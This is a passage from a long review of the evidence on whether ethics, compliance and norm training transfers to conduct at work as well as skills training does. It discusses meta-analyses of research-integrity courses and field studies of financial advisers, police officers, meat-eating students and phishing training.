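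A better comparison uses studies that measured both outcomes in the same people. In 17 such data points, covering 839 people, the average effect was 0.66 on learning and 0.44 on job behaviour:

T = 0.44 / 0.66 ≈ 0.67

About two thirds of the gain reached the job. The article gives the average decrease from learning to behaviour as 0.77, which does not match the drop of 0.22 between these two averages. Five more data points, covering 258 people, came from studies that also measured results. In those studies, the effect fell from an unusually large 2.20 on learning to 0.63 on the job, a ratio of 0.29. Weighting the two sets by number of people gives a combined ratio of about 0.47.

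So the best available estimate from Arthur and colleagues is between a half and two thirds. It is imprecise because the individual effects varied greatly. Almost all of the 397 effect sizes also came from journal articles, and the researchers did not correct for publication bias.

Measurement error probably pulls the ratio down. Supervisors' ratings are often less consistent than test scores, and random error in a measure widens the spread of scores, which makes d smaller. Suppose that 80% of the variation in the test scores reflected real differences between people, but only 50% of the variation in the ratings did. Correcting for this means dividing each d by the square root of its percentage:

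T = (0.44 / √0.5) / (0.66 / √0.8) ≈ 0.84

The two percentages are invented, but any study that measures a skill with a good test and a norm with a vague rating could make the norm seem to transfer worse than the skill when it does not.

*The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011) repeats a 1982 figure that only 10% of spending on training transfers to the job. These ratios are far more encouraging, but the two are hard to compare because the 1982 figure is about money and the ratios are about how much of an improvement carries over. A company could waste most of its budget on courses that teach nothing and still see good transfer from the rest.

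The gains do not seem to fade quickly either. Researchers measured learning an average of 26 days after training and job behaviour 134 days after, and the length of the delay barely correlated with the size of the effect (0.03). That correlation compares different courses, so it can't show whether any one group of trainees improved or declined. Baldwin, Ford and Blume (2017), in *The State of Transfer of Training Research*, describe a study in which a longer delay lowered scores on a standardized skill test but not supervisors' ratings of how well people had generalized the skill. Perhaps people remember the parts of a course they use at work and forget the rest.

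### Which skills transfer, and for whom

How far workplace training transfers varies widely between people and between kinds of skill. In *Transfer of Training* (2010), Blume, Ford and colleagues pooled 89 studies of what predicts transfer. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor. Grossman and Salas cite an earlier meta-analysis that put its correlation with transfer at 0.43, which would account for about 18% of the variation. In the 2010 analysis, conscientiousness, motivation, a supportive workplace and taking the course voluntarily also predicted transfer, but age, gender, education and experience did not. Extra measures before or after the course, such as setting goals, had little or no effect.

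Most of these predictors mattered more for open skills than for closed ones. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a research summary for child-welfare agencies, defines closed skills as those people should perform the same way every time, while open skills leave more freedom in how to perform them. Persuading a surgeon to stay within budget is an open skill, and an accountant who dislikes arguments can put it off indefinitely. Entering an invoice in the hospital's accounting software is a closed skill, and the accountant's motivation matters less because the software will not accept an incomplete invoice.

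Norms resemble open skills in this respect. Nobody prescribes how to decline an improper request, and people can easily avoid the conversation by agreeing to it. Comparing an ethics course with a software course would therefore confuse the difference between norms and skills with the difference between open and closed skills. Leadership or negotiation training would make a fairer comparison. The closest match in Arthur and colleagues' data is probably training in interpersonal skills, which had the smallest average effect on job behaviour (0.54).

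However, Blume and colleagues' results do not show that open skills transfer less. Their meta-analysis pooled correlations, and correlations show which trainees transfer more than others. If every trainee lost half of what they had learned, the correlations could be as high as if nobody had lost anything.

Blume and colleagues also found consistently higher correlations when the same person supplied both measures on the same occasion. Suppose the accountant fills in a questionnaire that asks about motivation and then about how often the training has been useful. A good mood, or a wish to look keen, will raise both answers, and the two will correlate even if the training changed nothing. QIC-WD notes that researchers often rely on self-reports because they are the simplest to collect. One standard questionnaire asks trainees whether they can do their jobs better by using what they learned.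 Baldwin and colleagues add that, in their experience as trainers, people expect to transfer much more than they do.

The workplace still matters in studies with stronger designs. In *Applying Trained Skills on the Job*, Tracey, Tannenbaum and Kavanagh (1995) studied 505 supermarket managers in 52 stores who had taken a course in supervision. The climate for using the training and the store's culture of learning were both related to how the managers behaved afterwards, even after the researchers controlled for the managers' earlier behaviour and what they had learned. Martin (2010), in *Workplace Climate and Peer Support as Determinants of Training Transfer*, compared supervisors' ratings from before and after a course, and found larger improvements among trainees who had more support from their peers or worked in a division with a better climate. If a norm weakens among unhelpful colleagues,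 that is therefore not a weakness peculiar to norms.

Anxiety can interfere with the transfer of skills too. *Transfer of Training and Knowledge Management*, a chapter written for writing teachers, describes a study of novice pilots who moved from a simulator to a real cockpit, where they could crash. Among those with high emotional stability, the ones who had done well in the simulator needed 9.4 fewer hours (17%) to earn a license. Anxious trainees who had done equally well in the simulator did only a little better in the real cockpit than those who had struggled.

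### Transfer follows shared components

The poor results for brain training and the fairly good ones for workplace courses fit Thorndike and Woodworth's 1901 theory of "identical elements", which holds that training transfers to the extent that the two tasks share elements. A course on supervision has much more in common with a supervisor's job than chess has with algebra.

The psychologists Singley and Anderson largely avoided the theory's circularity in the 1980s by breaking skills down into explicit rules of the form "if this is the situation and this is the goal, do that". They taught people several text-editing programs in turn, and the number of rules that two programs shared predicted how much learning the first helped people learn the second. Learning one program could help with another that looked different, as long as both required the same underlying steps.

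The same analysis could apply to the accountant's move. Suppose writing the hospital's quarterly report takes 50 rules, and 35 of them also apply at the supermarket, such as matching each cost to the period it belongs to. If all the rules are equally hard to learn, the accountant arrives with 70% of the skill. The accountant has to learn the other 15 rules, such as which costs a research grant may cover, from new training or from mistakes.

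This account gives some reason for optimism, because trainers can choose which components to include. Baldwin and colleagues describe a college baseball team whose batters practiced against 45 pitches a day. One group faced 15 fastballs, then 15 curveballs, then 15 change-ups (slow pitches disguised as fast ones), while the other faced the same pitches in a mixed order. The mixed-order group hit worse in practice but better in games. In a game the batter has to recognize each pitch before hitting it, and only the mixed practice included that step.

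The baseball result also shows a weakness of the transfer ratio. The first group's ratio was worse partly because its practice scores were so high. A course in batting or honesty that drills people on one predictable kind of case will tend to produce a large gain in the classroom and a low T.

If norms work the same way, the accountant's norm about conflicts of interest should transfer only as far as its components do. The accountant knows to declare a conflict, but the course was about concert tickets and gave no rule that would prompt this response when the sister's firm bids. Failing to declare the conflict would be an ordinary failure of transfer that also occurs with skills, as when a batter with a good swing misses a curveball.

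### A fair benchmark for norms

If an employer teaches a norm for a particular job and checks a few months later whether people follow it there, the comparable transfer ratio for skills is roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and perhaps higher after allowing for measurement error. A norm with a ratio of 0.6 would transfer about as well as a typical workplace skill, and one with a ratio of 0.2 would transfer clearly less well. A ratio of 0.45 would be inconclusive because the skill studies vary so much.

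Far transfer of skills is close to zero, so norms could hardly transfer less than skills at this distance unless the training backfired. For example, a course on expense claims that fails to make people more honest with their families has done no worse than chess lessons that fail to improve reading. A far-transfer study can therefore show that norms transfer better than skills, or that neither transfers, but it is poorly suited to showing that norms transfer worse.

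The accountant's move to the hospital lies between these two distances, so neither benchmark fits it. The workplace studies mostly follow people who return to the job they trained for, while the cognitive studies test people on tasks almost unrelated to their training. Singley and Anderson's results suggest that a skill's ratio in the middle range could be almost anything, depending on how many components the old and new jobs share. To get a skill benchmark for such a move, researchers must measure an open skill, such as negotiation, in the same people making the same move, and measure it in the same way as the norm.

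## Meta-analyses of ethics and compliance training

To compare ethics training with training in workplace skills, we need to know both how much people improved on a test at the end of a course and how much better they behaved at work some months later. Researchers have evaluated well over a hundred ethics courses, but nearly always with written tests. The meta-analyses therefore contain a fair amount of evidence about what people learn on these courses, but very little about whether they use it.

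### Average effects

Most of this research covers science and business. In the early 1990s, after serious cases of misconduct, US agencies began to require grant recipients to take training in the responsible conduct of research. The courses cover topics like who counts as an author and how to treat human subjects.

In 2009, Antes and colleagues published the first large analysis of ethics courses in the sciences. They pooled 26 evaluations with 3,041 participants, mostly doctoral students, and found an average d of 0.42. Mumford, a co-author, summarizes the analysis in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training* (2017). In *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 business ethics programs and found a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

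Two larger analyses followed in 2017. Watts and colleagues covered 66 studies of 106 science courses, with 10,069 participants. Medeiros and colleagues covered 83 studies of business ethics courses. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) was narrower and excluded courses that were not about research, such as general ethics courses for nurses. Its 30 studies yielded 75 effect sizes, averaging 0.52.

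How good these averages sound depends partly on the labels researchers use. Mumford calls 0.42 weak, while Gulseren and Turner (2019) call anything from 0.3 to 0.7 moderate in *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions*, a report for a Canadian business school.

A bigger problem is that an overall average mixes very different kinds of learning. Watts and colleagues found an average effect of 0.61 for courses shorter than 8 hours and 0.39 for those of 16 hours or more. Katsarov and colleagues suspect that the longer courses showed smaller effects because many of them tested moral reasoning, which takes much longer to change, while many of the short ones tested whether people remembered the rules.

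### Effects by type of test

The table lists each outcome separately, with the number of effect sizes in brackets. Katsarov and colleagues report Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples. The ranges come from Gulseren and Turner, who describe effects as minimal (below 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7) or high (above 0.7).

| Outcome | Research integrity (Katsarov and colleagues) | Science ethics (Watts and colleagues) | Business ethics (Medeiros and colleagues) |
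|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.64 (28) | 0.78 (27) | – |
| Sensitivity to ethical issues | 0.42 (13) | 0.3 to 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.41 (23), including judgment and decisions | 0.39 (47) | Below 0.3 |
| Moral judgment | Included above | 0.25 (13) | Below 0.3 |
| Ethical decisions, usually on written cases | Included above | 0.3 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 |
| Attitudes | 0.46 (6) | – | Below 0.3 |
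| Behaviour, broadly defined | 0.69 (5) | – | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Knowledge improves more than reasoning in both science analyses. This is unsurprising, because a knowledge test closely matches the course content. Katsarov and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about what does not count as a contribution to a paper. For the accountant, a similar question might be which gifts from a food wholesaler staff must declare. Answering such questions correctly shows that someone has learned the material, but requires hardly any transfer.

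Tests of decisions on written cases are a little further from the training. In one test by Mumford and colleagues, people read a story set in their own field, such as biology or engineering. Several events follow, and for each one they choose two of 8 to 12 possible responses, which differ in how ethical they are. The subject matter can be new, but people know that a decision is needed, choose from listed options, and lose no money by choosing an honest one.

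The Defining Issues Test, a standard test of moral reasoning, covers material even further from a research course. It presents general moral dilemmas and scores how much people prefer principled reasons to selfish or conventional ones. Katsarov and colleagues note that it showed no significant improvement in any study they included, even one where other tests showed large effects. Watts and colleagues likewise found smaller effects on off-the-shelf tests like this one than on tests designed for research ethics.

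This is probably the closest the ethics literature comes to comparing near and far transfer, and it fits the pattern for skills, in which gains shrink as the test becomes less like the training. But that may not be the only reason for the smaller gains, because if moral reasoning develops over years, a two-day course would produce little gain even on a test full of laboratory stories.

### How few effects concern conduct

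Katsarov and colleagues found the largest effect, 0.69, for behaviour. This category includes planned behaviour, moral courage and people's confidence in their ability to act, so the result does not show that norms transfer well to what people do at work. One measure the researchers classed as behavioural was careless answering of a questionnaire, which they took as a sign that someone did not value science.

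The figure is also based on only five effects and 121 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.03. So at most five of the 75 effects (7%) could come from observed conduct, and the breadth of the category suggests that fewer do. The moderate effect on behaviour in business courses deserves similar caution.

*How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, examines the tests used to evaluate training and does not pool effects. It covers 162 articles published up to March 2023. Only 46 used or described a measure that its authors called validated. The reviewers ended up with 15 measures after removing those that were unavailable, had no supporting evidence or were not about research, and adding some that experts suggested.

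Only two of the 15 measures cover behaviour, and both rely on people's reports about themselves or others. For one of them, members of a laboratory report how often its head treats them with respect. This is useful information about the head, but it is very different from checking the laboratory's data for fraud.

Van Loon and colleagues also found that none of the 15 measures had evidence of criterion validity, the degree to which scores correlate as expected with a related outcome. For example, people who know the rules for citation should also cite correctly. Without such evidence, nobody knows whether a gain on the test predicts better conduct. Researchers often use these tests before and after a course, but none had evidence of test–retest reliability, so it is unclear how much scores would change without the course.

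The evidence on medical ethics training is slightly better. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies of medical students and doctors. Most used questionnaires, and half used knowledge tests. Two used a practical examination of clinical skills, which shows how doctors act when they know someone is assessing them. The instruments also included reviews of clinical charts, which at least record work with real patients.

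Mumford gives two reasons why evaluators of research courses avoid measuring real misconduct: doing so raises ethical problems, and misconduct is rare enough to be hard to study. In the earlier example, a course cuts the share of accountants who would falsify a hospital report from 8% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 550 accountants in each group, but the average sample in Katsarov and colleagues' analysis was 48.

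Organizations can sometimes use their own records as evidence. The University of Oklahoma gives an ethics course to about 600 doctoral students a year. Mumford reports that after the course began, the graduate dean received fewer false complaints of misconduct and heard about serious cases sooner, from people who had taken the course. This is encouraging, because reporting misconduct is a form of conduct. But Mumford helped to develop the course, and there was no comparison university. If nearly all doctoral students take the course, it is also unsurprising that those who reported misconduct had taken it.

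### How weak designs affect the results

In 2010, Antes and colleagues gave Mumford's test of written decisions to 173 doctoral students before and after 21 ordinary research-ethics courses. The average effect was −0.08, essentially zero, compared with 0.42 in the meta-analysis a year earlier.

Mumford points out that many studies in the earlier analysis had outside funding, so they may have evaluated unusually good courses. The students' answers also suggested that the training had made some of them defensive or complacent, because they assumed that having taken an ethics course meant they were ethical. The 2010 study had only about eight students per course and no comparison group. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that the published average applies to any particular employer's course.

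Several features of the evaluations tend to make courses look better:

- Without a control group, researchers can mistake practice with the test, or ordinary development during a degree, for an effect of the course. Katsarov and colleagues found signs that such studies overestimate effects, especially on knowledge.
- Studies with low response rates also found larger effects, perhaps because people who liked the course were more willing to take the second test.
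- Gulseren and Turner report that effects were larger when the same person taught the course and evaluated it.
- Researchers may leave out disappointing results. Katsarov and colleagues describe a study that used two tests of judgment but gave no statistics for the one that showed no significant effect.

Correcting for missing studies reduced Katsarov and colleagues' average effect on judgment from 0.41 to 0.33. They found no sign of missing studies for the other outcomes. The average effect was almost the same in unpublished work (0.50) as in peer-reviewed work (0.55).

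Counting successful studies can be more misleading than averaging their effects. Moreira and colleagues classed 19 of their 26 studies as positive. One of the 19 found a significant difference on only one of six scales. Another reported a dramatic improvement but gave no statistics. In two more, the positive result came from a pilot trial, not the follow-up. Only five of the 26 studies described random assignment, and many participants were volunteers, who may already have been more interested in ethics.

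Some weaknesses in a study can make training look less effective than it is. People who want to look good may give the approved answers before the course, which leaves little room for improvement afterwards. Katsarov and colleagues found larger effects in studies that tried to control for this. The evidence on control groups is mixed. According to Gulseren and Turner, Waples and colleagues found the largest effects in studies that had both a control group and a test before the course. Readers therefore can't correct for weak study design by reducing every estimate by a standard amount.

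Even the scoring method can greatly change the measured effect. In evaluations of the Oklahoma course, the average d was 0.91 when the researchers scored students' answers in their usual way, and 1.4 when they used the same answers to count how many students reached a minimum standard set by experts. Mumford explains that the usual method compresses the scores.

### Which courses work best

Courses in which people work out what they themselves would do have the clearest advantage. Katsarov and colleagues divided courses into three types. Theoretical courses included no discussion of concrete problems. Deliberative courses included mostly intellectual discussion of them, such as debates about which option was right. Practical courses also covered the emotions and pressures involved, for example through role play.

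| Type of course | Effect on knowledge | Effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 0.53 (8) | Too few studies |
| Deliberative | 0.48 (12) | 0.13 (12) |
| Practical | 1.01 (8) | 0.63 (11) |

The difference in judgment is striking because many teachers regard case discussion as the best method. It is also consistent with transfer, because role play resembles a real conversation with an impatient chair more closely than a seminar on loyalty and duty does. However, the studies measured the benefit with tests, and an accountant faces no consequences for displeasing an actor in a role play.

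Research on reasoning strategies supports the same conclusion. Watts and colleagues found especially good results for courses that taught people to analyze emotions, forecast what might happen and consider the consequences. The two-day Oklahoma course teaches these strategies through cases and role play. Its students learn to question their first judgment and to think about everyone a decision affects. Their use of such strategies improved by an average of 0.7. In separate experiments that prompted people to use some of these strategies, those who used them well made more ethical decisions on written cases.

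The evidence for cases and repeated practice is less consistent. In the 2009 science analysis, the best courses had effects of 0.50 to 0.70. They lasted more than nine hours, used real cases, spread several kinds of exercise over time and included plenty of discussion between teachers and students. But Katsarov and colleagues found that neither the number of cases nor repeated practice made a significant difference. They suggest that courses with very many cases may cover each one superficially. Courses that combined more teaching methods did worse on judgment after adjustment for other features.

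It is also uncertain whether people should learn ethics only with others in their field. An earlier review recommended this as a "golden rule", and Watts and colleagues found larger effects for field-specific issues than for ethics in general. But Katsarov and colleagues found almost the same gain in knowledge for single-field and mixed groups (0.65 and 0.61). Perhaps biologists need cases about biology but can discuss them just as well in a group that includes chemists. Mixed groups may even improve transfer, because their members see the same principle in more than one setting, but none of these analyses tested that directly.

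The results on teaching rules are the most relevant to compliance training, which often consists mainly of explaining a code of conduct. Courses in which people applied research guidelines had an average effect of 0.81 on knowledge, compared with 0.43 for courses that covered guidelines only superficially. The average effect on judgment was 0.37 for courses that applied guidelines and 1.08 for courses that taught none, but the 1.08 comes from only three effects, so it is weak evidence for dropping guidelines. However, when Katsarov and colleagues combined all the outcomes and allowed for other features, courses without guidelines also did better than courses that covered them superficially.

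They offer two explanations. People may resist conclusions they did not reach themselves, or they may stop thinking once they are given the answer. The second would be bad for transfer, since a memorized rule is little help in a case it does not mention. According to Gulseren and Turner, Waples and colleagues also found larger effects for courses meant to develop people's ethics than for compliance training.

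All these comparisons need caution because the courses differed in many ways. Statistical models can adjust for some differences, but Katsarov and colleagues chose theirs from hundreds of candidates. Their best model for knowledge used eight coefficients to explain 28 effects and accounted for all the variation between studies. That close a fit is probably partly due to chance, given how many models they tried. The advantage of practical courses is more believable than the other results because it appeared for both knowledge and judgment and remained when the researchers left out individual studies.

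### How long the effects last

Norms have to last as well as transfer, but there is little evidence on whether they last. Eight of Moreira and colleagues' 26 medical studies tested people again months or years later. Four found that the effect had lasted, three found that it had not, and one had mixed results. A 2016 review of research-integrity training by Marušić and colleagues, which van Loon and colleagues quote, found very low-quality evidence of some effects on attitudes and only minimal or short-lived effects on knowledge.

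The Oklahoma course did better on one test. Six months after taking it, students thought aloud while working through four ethical scenarios, and they paid more attention to other people's perspectives, likely outcomes and backup plans than untrained students or faculty did. These were different groups of people, so some of the gap may have existed before the course.

There is more evidence on diversity training, with separate results for knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. *A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training Evaluation* (Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues, 2016) pooled 260 independent samples and found an average effect of 0.38. Effects were larger for knowledge and for how much people liked the training than for attitudes and behaviour. The effect on attitudes faded over time, while knowledge remained stable and in some cases grew.

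This fits the idea that people can remember a lesson but lose the motivation to act on it. The accountant may still recite the rule on conflicts of interest long after it has stopped seeming important. But fading attitudes don't show that conduct got worse, and the behaviour category covers skills as well as how people treat their colleagues. Bezrukova and colleagues also found larger effects when the training lasted longer, taught skills as well as awareness, and was part of a wider diversity effort. The last result is similar to the finding that supervisors use more of their training in stores with a supportive climate.

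Harassment training shows a similar gap between knowledge and conduct. In 2016, a task force of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, reviewed the evidence. It concluded that training can help people recognize harassment, but that much of the training in the previous 30 years had failed to prevent it, partly because employers had focused on avoiding legal liability.

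### Why similar effect sizes do not mean equal transfer

People seem to learn the content of ethics courses about as well as the content of other workplace training. Workplace training had an average effect of 0.63 on learning in Arthur and colleagues' analysis, and research-integrity training had an effect of 0.64 on knowledge. The ethics figure may be somewhat inflated because it includes studies without a control group.

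For workplace skills, studies that measured both learning and job behaviour in the same people gave a transfer ratio of about 0.67. The ethics meta-analyses don't report both results for the same people, so a comparable ratio can't be calculated from them.

The table of outcomes doesn't provide a sound ratio to compare with the one for skills. In Katsarov and colleagues' results, the effect on judgment divided by the effect on knowledge is 0.41 / 0.64 = 0.64, almost exactly the ratio for skills. But this compares two kinds of test, taken mostly around the end of the course, and doesn't measure what people did at work. The effect on behaviour divided by the effect on knowledge is 1.08, but this ratio has the same flaw as one calculated from Arthur and colleagues' overall averages, and the behaviour category includes plans and confidence.

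The tests also favor ethics courses over skills courses. A supervisor's rating of negotiation covers months of ordinary work, in which the employee has to notice when to negotiate and be willing to do it. Such ratings are closer to typical transfer, while most ethics results are at best evidence of maximum transfer. If people fail to follow norms mainly because they are unwilling to, the ethics tests would miss most of the failures.

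On the other hand, d can make real improvements in conduct look trivial. The course described earlier halves the share of accountants who would falsify a report, from 8% to 4%. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.27 for the untrained group. So d is 0.04 / 0.27, or about 0.15, which is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. A skill course with a d of 0.15 on job performance would probably disappoint the hospital, but an ethics course that prevented half of its false reports might be well worth the money.

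## Field studies of conduct after ethics training

Few researchers have observed what people do after they leave an ethics course. *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching*, a systematic review, found that most studies of behaviour after such courses used substitutes for observed conduct, such as people's predictions of what they might do. A handful of other studies used misconduct records, court cases, restaurant receipts or observers in police cars. Some found clear improvements in conduct, one found an improvement at work that lasted only about three months, and the largest randomized trial found almost no improvement.

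### Better conduct in a familiar job

The largest study concerns American investment advisers, who have to pass exams, including the Series 66, before they can sell investment advice. Until 2010, 80% of the Series 66 questions covered rules and ethics, such as how advisers may charge for their work and their duty to put clients' interests first, and the other 20% covered technical material. In 2010, after calls for more technical training, the split changed to 50–50. The technical topics in NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) include net present value and types of investment risk.

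Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed an old exam, which covered more ethics, with those who had passed a new one. The advisers compared worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the old exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, adds that this difference applied to any given year after the exam. The data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers from 2007 to 2017.

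The study needed a large sample because misconduct is rare. About 8% of people in these jobs have a record of misconduct, which can be anything from failing to explain a risk to theft. Suppose 1% of advisers who took the new exam commit misconduct in a given year, compared with 0.75% of those who took the old one. Researchers would need about 22,000 advisers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year's records.

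The main weakness is that the exams were not randomly assigned. Everyone who took the old exam qualified before 2010, so the two groups entered the profession at different times, many of them on opposite sides of a financial crisis. The researchers controlled for experience, and comparing people in the same office removes many other differences. But this kind of comparison cannot completely separate the effect of the exam from the effect of the year people took it. The records also omit undiscovered misconduct.

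The exam change had the largest effect on the least experienced advisers, and little or no effect on people who had committed misconduct in earlier jobs as financial representatives. Sutherland suggests that early exposure to ethics prepares people to behave well later. The results would also fit the idea that a new norm has to compete with the norms people already hold.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial with 28 patrol officers in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers matched the officers in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to take a 40-hour course in procedural justice, which means letting people tell their side, staying neutral, treating them with respect and showing trustworthy motives. The course included role play, and the officers had a one-hour refresher about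 three months later. The other officers had half a day of training on how to patrol high-crime streets. Each group then patrolled its own randomly chosen set of 60 such streets for nine months.

Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and coded 508 interactions with the public. The trained officers behaved more fairly overall (d = 0.39) and showed less disrespect (d = −0.51). They also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets fell by 14% relative to the other streets. Residents there became less likely than residents of the other streets to think that the police harassed people or used too much force. However, their views of police fairness and legitimacy in general did not change.

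The effect on fair treatment is not far below the 0.54 that Arthur and colleagues found for the effect of interpersonal-skills training on job behaviour. But the officers knew an observer was in the car, so those who had taken the course may have been showing what they could do rather than what they usually did. The arrest records and the residents' answers do not have this weakness.

A more serious problem is that the two groups had different orders. Weisburd and colleagues encouraged the trained officers to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the others focused only on crime. The course also included plans for supervising the trained officers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from instructions and supervision, which an officer would no longer have after moving to another department. With only 14 officers in each group, a few unusual people could also have affected the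 results. The small sample is less worrying in light of a much larger randomized trial of 1,854 officers in Mexico City. In *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, Canales et al. (2025) found that procedural-justice training improved both the officers' perceptions of policing and their behaviour in the field.

### Private honesty and conduct at the roadside

Following a norm of fair treatment rarely costs an officer money, but refusing bribes does. In *Proud to Belong*, Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2025) tested a norm against bribery among traffic police in and around Accra, the capital of Ghana. About a third of Ghanaians who come into contact with the police have to pay a bribe or do a favour. An officer who catches a speeding driver is supposed to give a warning or file a case that leads to court, but can take cash instead.

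The researchers randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts for a two-day training program, with the days a week apart. About half of the officers in those districts attended, depending on their duty rosters. They discussed why they had joined the police, practised communication in role plays and adopted a shared identity as "Agents of Change". The trainer sent reminders to their WhatsApp groups about once a month for six months, and in December 2019 the police held a ceremony and gave them lapel pins.

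Twenty months after the training, the researchers telephoned 412 officers and tested their honesty with a game. Each officer tossed a coin four times in private and earned 10 cedis for each tail reported. The maximum of 40 cedis was worth more than three hours' wages. If everyone told the truth, about 31% of officers would report three or four tails. Nearly twice that share did so in the districts without training. Officers who had taken the course were about 17 percentage points less likely to report three or four, which would mean the training eliminated more than half of the apparent cheating.

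That estimate depends on the rosters having been close to random. In a stricter comparison that included everyone in the chosen districts, even officers who never attended, the drop was about 11 points and was not statistically significant after adjustment for other differences. However, a drop in reports of exactly three tails was significant. The officers' values and attitudes toward citizens also improved, but some of those results weakened after corrections for the number of outcomes and the small number of districts.

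Conduct on the road improved for a much shorter time. In 17 districts with usable records, the researchers counted traffic cases, court orders, convictions and fines. Before the training, officers in the comparison districts filed an average of 0.19 cases each per month. In the three months after it, monthly cases per officer in the trained districts rose by 0.26 relative to the comparison districts, and convictions rose by a similar amount. The increase in fines lasted for up to six months. Over the whole period after the training, the average effect was not significant on any of the four measures.

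Harris and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. One is that the reminders stopped. Activity on the road rose again briefly in February and March 2020, after the December ceremony. Officers may also have met resistance from their superiors. Lower-ranked officers in the trained districts were about 12 percentage points less likely to be promoted than their counterparts elsewhere, all of whom were promoted. A third possibility, which the researchers consider less likely, is that drivers everywhere began to break fewer traffic laws or offer fewer bribes.

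The result resembles the earlier prediction that a norm will weaken where the workplace rewards lapses, while the private honesty fits the opposing view that a norm can last once it becomes part of someone's identity. However, the road data could easily have missed a modest lasting effect, because they come from only 11 reporting units, only half of the officers in the trained districts had taken the course, and the pandemic began within a year. More cases could also mean that officers were working harder rather than taking fewer bribes.

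### Lunch after a class on meat

Students' lunch purchases are a more direct test of whether an ethics class changes what people want to do, because students choosing lunch don't have to worry about employers and disciplinary rules the way police officers and investment advisers do.

In the first such experiment, published in 2020, researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to one of two topics. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a short video and had a 50-minute discussion. The other group did the same for charitable giving. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The drop is equivalent to a d of only about 0.14, but the lesson took little more than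 an hour or two. According to Scientific American, the students did not know anyone was studying their purchases.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the idea with 730 students in three classes. Half of the students also saw an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. Faunalytics, an animal-advocacy research group, summarises the study under the same title and reports that students came to think worse of factory farming, pledged to eat more plant-based food and changed their dining-hall purchases accordingly.

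In a separate randomized trial by Jalil and colleagues, students also bought less meat, this time after a 50-minute lecture on climate change and health. The trial tracked tens of thousands of meal purchases, according to the Vegan Society's *Research briefing*. Because the lecture covered the health benefits of eating less meat, some students may have changed their diet for the sake of their own health.

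These effects may be unusually easy to produce. The researchers chose meat partly because students' opinions about it vary and are unstable, whereas most accountants already have a firm view of fraud. Campus receipts also exclude any meat that students bought off campus. The lesson on charity did not change meat purchases, so the experiment provides no evidence that thinking about one ethical question makes people behave better on another.

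### Training that changed little

Far more people receive compliance training from their employers than attend philosophy seminars, and the best field evidence on compliance training is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Phishing emails trick people into clicking on harmful links or revealing their passwords. Over eight months, the employer sent its staff simulated phishing emails, using ten different messages. Anyone who clicked on a link failed the test.

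The researchers randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four of them, people who clicked saw a training page, which was either interactive or plain text and either general or about the email they had just received. The fifth group saw only an error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by just 2%. How recently people had completed their annual security course also made no clear difference.

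The content of the email mattered far more. HR Dive reports that 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed update to the vacation policy. A before-and-after study that used the vacation email first and the password email second could therefore make the training look like a great success.

Much of this was probably a failure to learn rather than to transfer. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the training materials. Users who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. Users who finished more of the plain-text training were more likely to click later.

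Ho and colleagues also describe Lain and colleagues' 15-month study of 14,000 employees, in which the trained group did worse than the untrained one. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but so did emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing future tests.

Some research-ethics courses may also do harm. As described earlier, Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research has*, found no overall improvement in written decisions. Decisions about the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, became less ethical. People became more aware of the situation and of their own motives, but less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives. They also became more willing to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility.

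Besides complacency, the researchers suggest that courses might make students overly anxious to avoid ethical problems altogether. For example, an accountant who thinks of ethics as a way to stay out of trouble might avoid asking whether a sister's bid is a conflict of interest. But without a comparison group, the study can't show that the courses caused the decline, and the answers were about imaginary cases. Only a fifth of the instructors the researchers contacted enrolled their courses, so the results may not represent research-ethics teaching in general.

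Regular practice after a course might help people who learn a norm but forget to use it. *Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) tested this with doctoral students in biology and biomedicine. After a course on professional decision-making, the researchers randomly assigned some students to a monthly exercise for five months. These students described a recent professional challenge and how they had responded, then planned how to use the course's strategies in future.

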